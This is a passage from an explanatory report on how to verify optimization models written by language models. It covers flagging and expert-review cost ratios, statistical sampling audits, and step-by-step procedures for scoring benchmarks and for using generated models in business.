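In all these figures, a wrong model means one with a wrong answer. Coincidental matches are rarer, so finding them takes more reviews. Among the matching NL4OPT answers, the full battery raised 155 flags, and about 36 of those models were faulty, for a ratio of 4.3. The example with 1,000 matching answers gives similar results for the judge:

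| Models that experts review | Reviews | Wrong models found | Worthwhile if a wrong model costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged models | 250 | 64 | 3.9 reviews |
| All the models | 1,000 | 70 | 14.3 reviews |
| The unflagged models, after the flagged ones | 750 | 6 | About 130 reviews |

A small workshop may lose no more on a slightly wrong monthly plan than a few reviews would cost, so it might check only the flagged models or none. An airline could lose far more on a faulty crew schedule than 130 reviews would cost, so it should have an expert read every model.

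### Certified flags first, opinions second

Li and Hai also suggest that reviewers start with the models that fail the battery, because each failure comes with a certificate that identifies the number changed and the response that a correct model could not have produced. Reviewers would then turn to the models flagged only by the judge's vote of five.

In the test without doubled objectives and redundant constraints, this combination caught 106 of the 108 mutants, or 98.1%. The vote alone would have caught 105, so the battery added only one. Its benefit was that 63 of the flags came with a certificate, and all seven false alarms were in the second group.

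Certificates are less reliable when a language model extracts the roles of the numbers from the text. In that setting, most of the battery's flags on matching NL4OPT answers were false alarms, so it makes sense to put a model in the first group only if it fails the version of the battery that skips doubtful labels. A stronger language model also helps. When DeepSeek-V4-flash both extracted the roles and wrote the models, the battery flagged 17 of its models for MAMO's complex problems, and all 17 had wrong answers.

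A counterexample from a logic solver also belongs in the first group, because the reviewer only has to check one plan against the problem text.

### Auditing a sample

An evaluator who can't afford to review every matching answer can review a random sample. Suppose experts read 100 matching outputs and find no faults. If the true share of wrong models were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of outputs reviewed:

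| Outputs reviewed, no faults found | Upper limit on the share of wrong models |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the experts find faults, the evaluator can correct the score. Suppose a generator matches the reference on 80% of a benchmark's problems, and 7 of 100 sampled matches are faulty. The corrected score is 80% × 0.93 = 74.4%. Because the sample is small, the true share of faulty matches could plausibly be from 3.4% to 13.7%, so the corrected score could be from about 69% to 77%.

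This correction only lowers the score. Some of the other 20% may be correct models that failed because of a wrong answer key or a different unit, so experts should sample the failures too. If a tenth of the failures turn out to be correct, the score rises by 2 points to 76.4%.

Each generator needs its own sample because the share of faulty matches varies widely between generators. At the rates Li and colleagues found, an evaluator who reviewed 100 matches from each generator would expect about 20 faulty models from *Solver-Informed RL*'s generator and 4 from Kimi-K2.5. The evaluator would not need to read all 866 matching outputs to show that the higher score of *Solver-Informed RL*'s generator is misleading.

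A judge can help choose which models the experts read, but they should also read some that it doesn't flag. In the example with 1,000 matches, reviewing all 250 flagged models would find 64 wrong ones, which is only a lower bound on the total. If the experts also read 100 of the other 750 and find no faults, at most about 3% of those 750, or 22 models, are likely to be wrong. The total is then likely between 64 and 86, after 350 reviews instead of 1,000.

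These calculations assume the experts recognize every wrong model. An evaluator can test this by mixing in mutants whose values match, without telling the experts which ones they are. If the experts catch only 80% of the mutants, they have probably also missed some real faults. The sample should include at most one output per problem, so a repeated mistake counts once.

### With reference models: scoring a benchmark

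For a benchmark that has reference models, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Check the references first. Solve each one, compare the result with the published value, and have experts compare the model with the text. Agreement among generated models can help to find doubtful values. Li and Hai listed 38 problems in four benchmarks where six of eight models passed the battery and agreed on a value other than the published one. None of these is a confirmed error, but they are good candidates for a second look.
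2. Compare answers on the original data. Have experts read a sample of the failures to find correct models that failed because of units, unclear wording or a wrong key.
3. Re-solve each matching model and its reference on several new data sets. Choose the data so that each constraint in the reference affects the value at least once. Reject a model if its value differs for any reason other than units.
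4. Try to prove that the remaining models are equivalent to their references. Graph comparison can quickly accept those that differ only in names and order. For the rest, use a logic solver. If it finds a counterexample, have an expert look at it, because the generator may have deliberately left out useless plans.
5. Send the undecided models to a judge, and then to experts if the budget allows. Count any that nobody has settled as undecided, not as correct.
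6. Have experts audit a random sample of the accepted models, in case a reference contains the same error.
7. Publish the share of matching answers, the share of models proved equivalent, the share left undecided, and the corrected score with its range.

Much of this work needs no expert. If no solver can solve an instance in reasonable time, the evaluator would have to skip step 3 but could still use the graph comparison from Wang and colleagues.

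### Without a reference: using a model in practice

A company that wants to use a generated model usually has only the problem text and people who know the business. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before any modelling, have a language model list every number and requirement in the text, with its role and the sentence it comes from. Someone who knows the problem should correct this list and settle any ambiguities, such as whether half a desk makes sense. The later checks depend on it.
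2. Have the generator write the mathematical model with labels from the list in place of numbers. Reject any model that leaves out a listed number. Then let a program produce the code from the mathematics, so that the two can't differ through a slip by the generator. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to rebuild the code from the mathematics, or the mathematics from the code. Without any language-model calls, it raised the number of outputs with proven agreement from 7,867 to 15,724.
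3. Solve the model, and use a separate script to check the plan against the listed requirements.
4. Run the battery with the corrected roles. Where possible, also use a logic solver to look for plans that the model allows but a requirement forbids, and for plans that meet every requirement but that the model forbids.
5. Ask a different language model to compare the text and the mathematical model line by line. It should quote the sentence behind each objection.
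6. Have an expert review the certified flags first and the judge's objections second. Use the cost ratio to decide whether the expert should also read models without flags. A model that the company will use every month usually deserves a full review, because an error could cause a loss each time.
7. Repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever the data change. If the requirements change, start again from the list. A smaller delivery of paint needs only new numbers, but a rule that every shelf must be sold with a desk needs a new constraint and another review.
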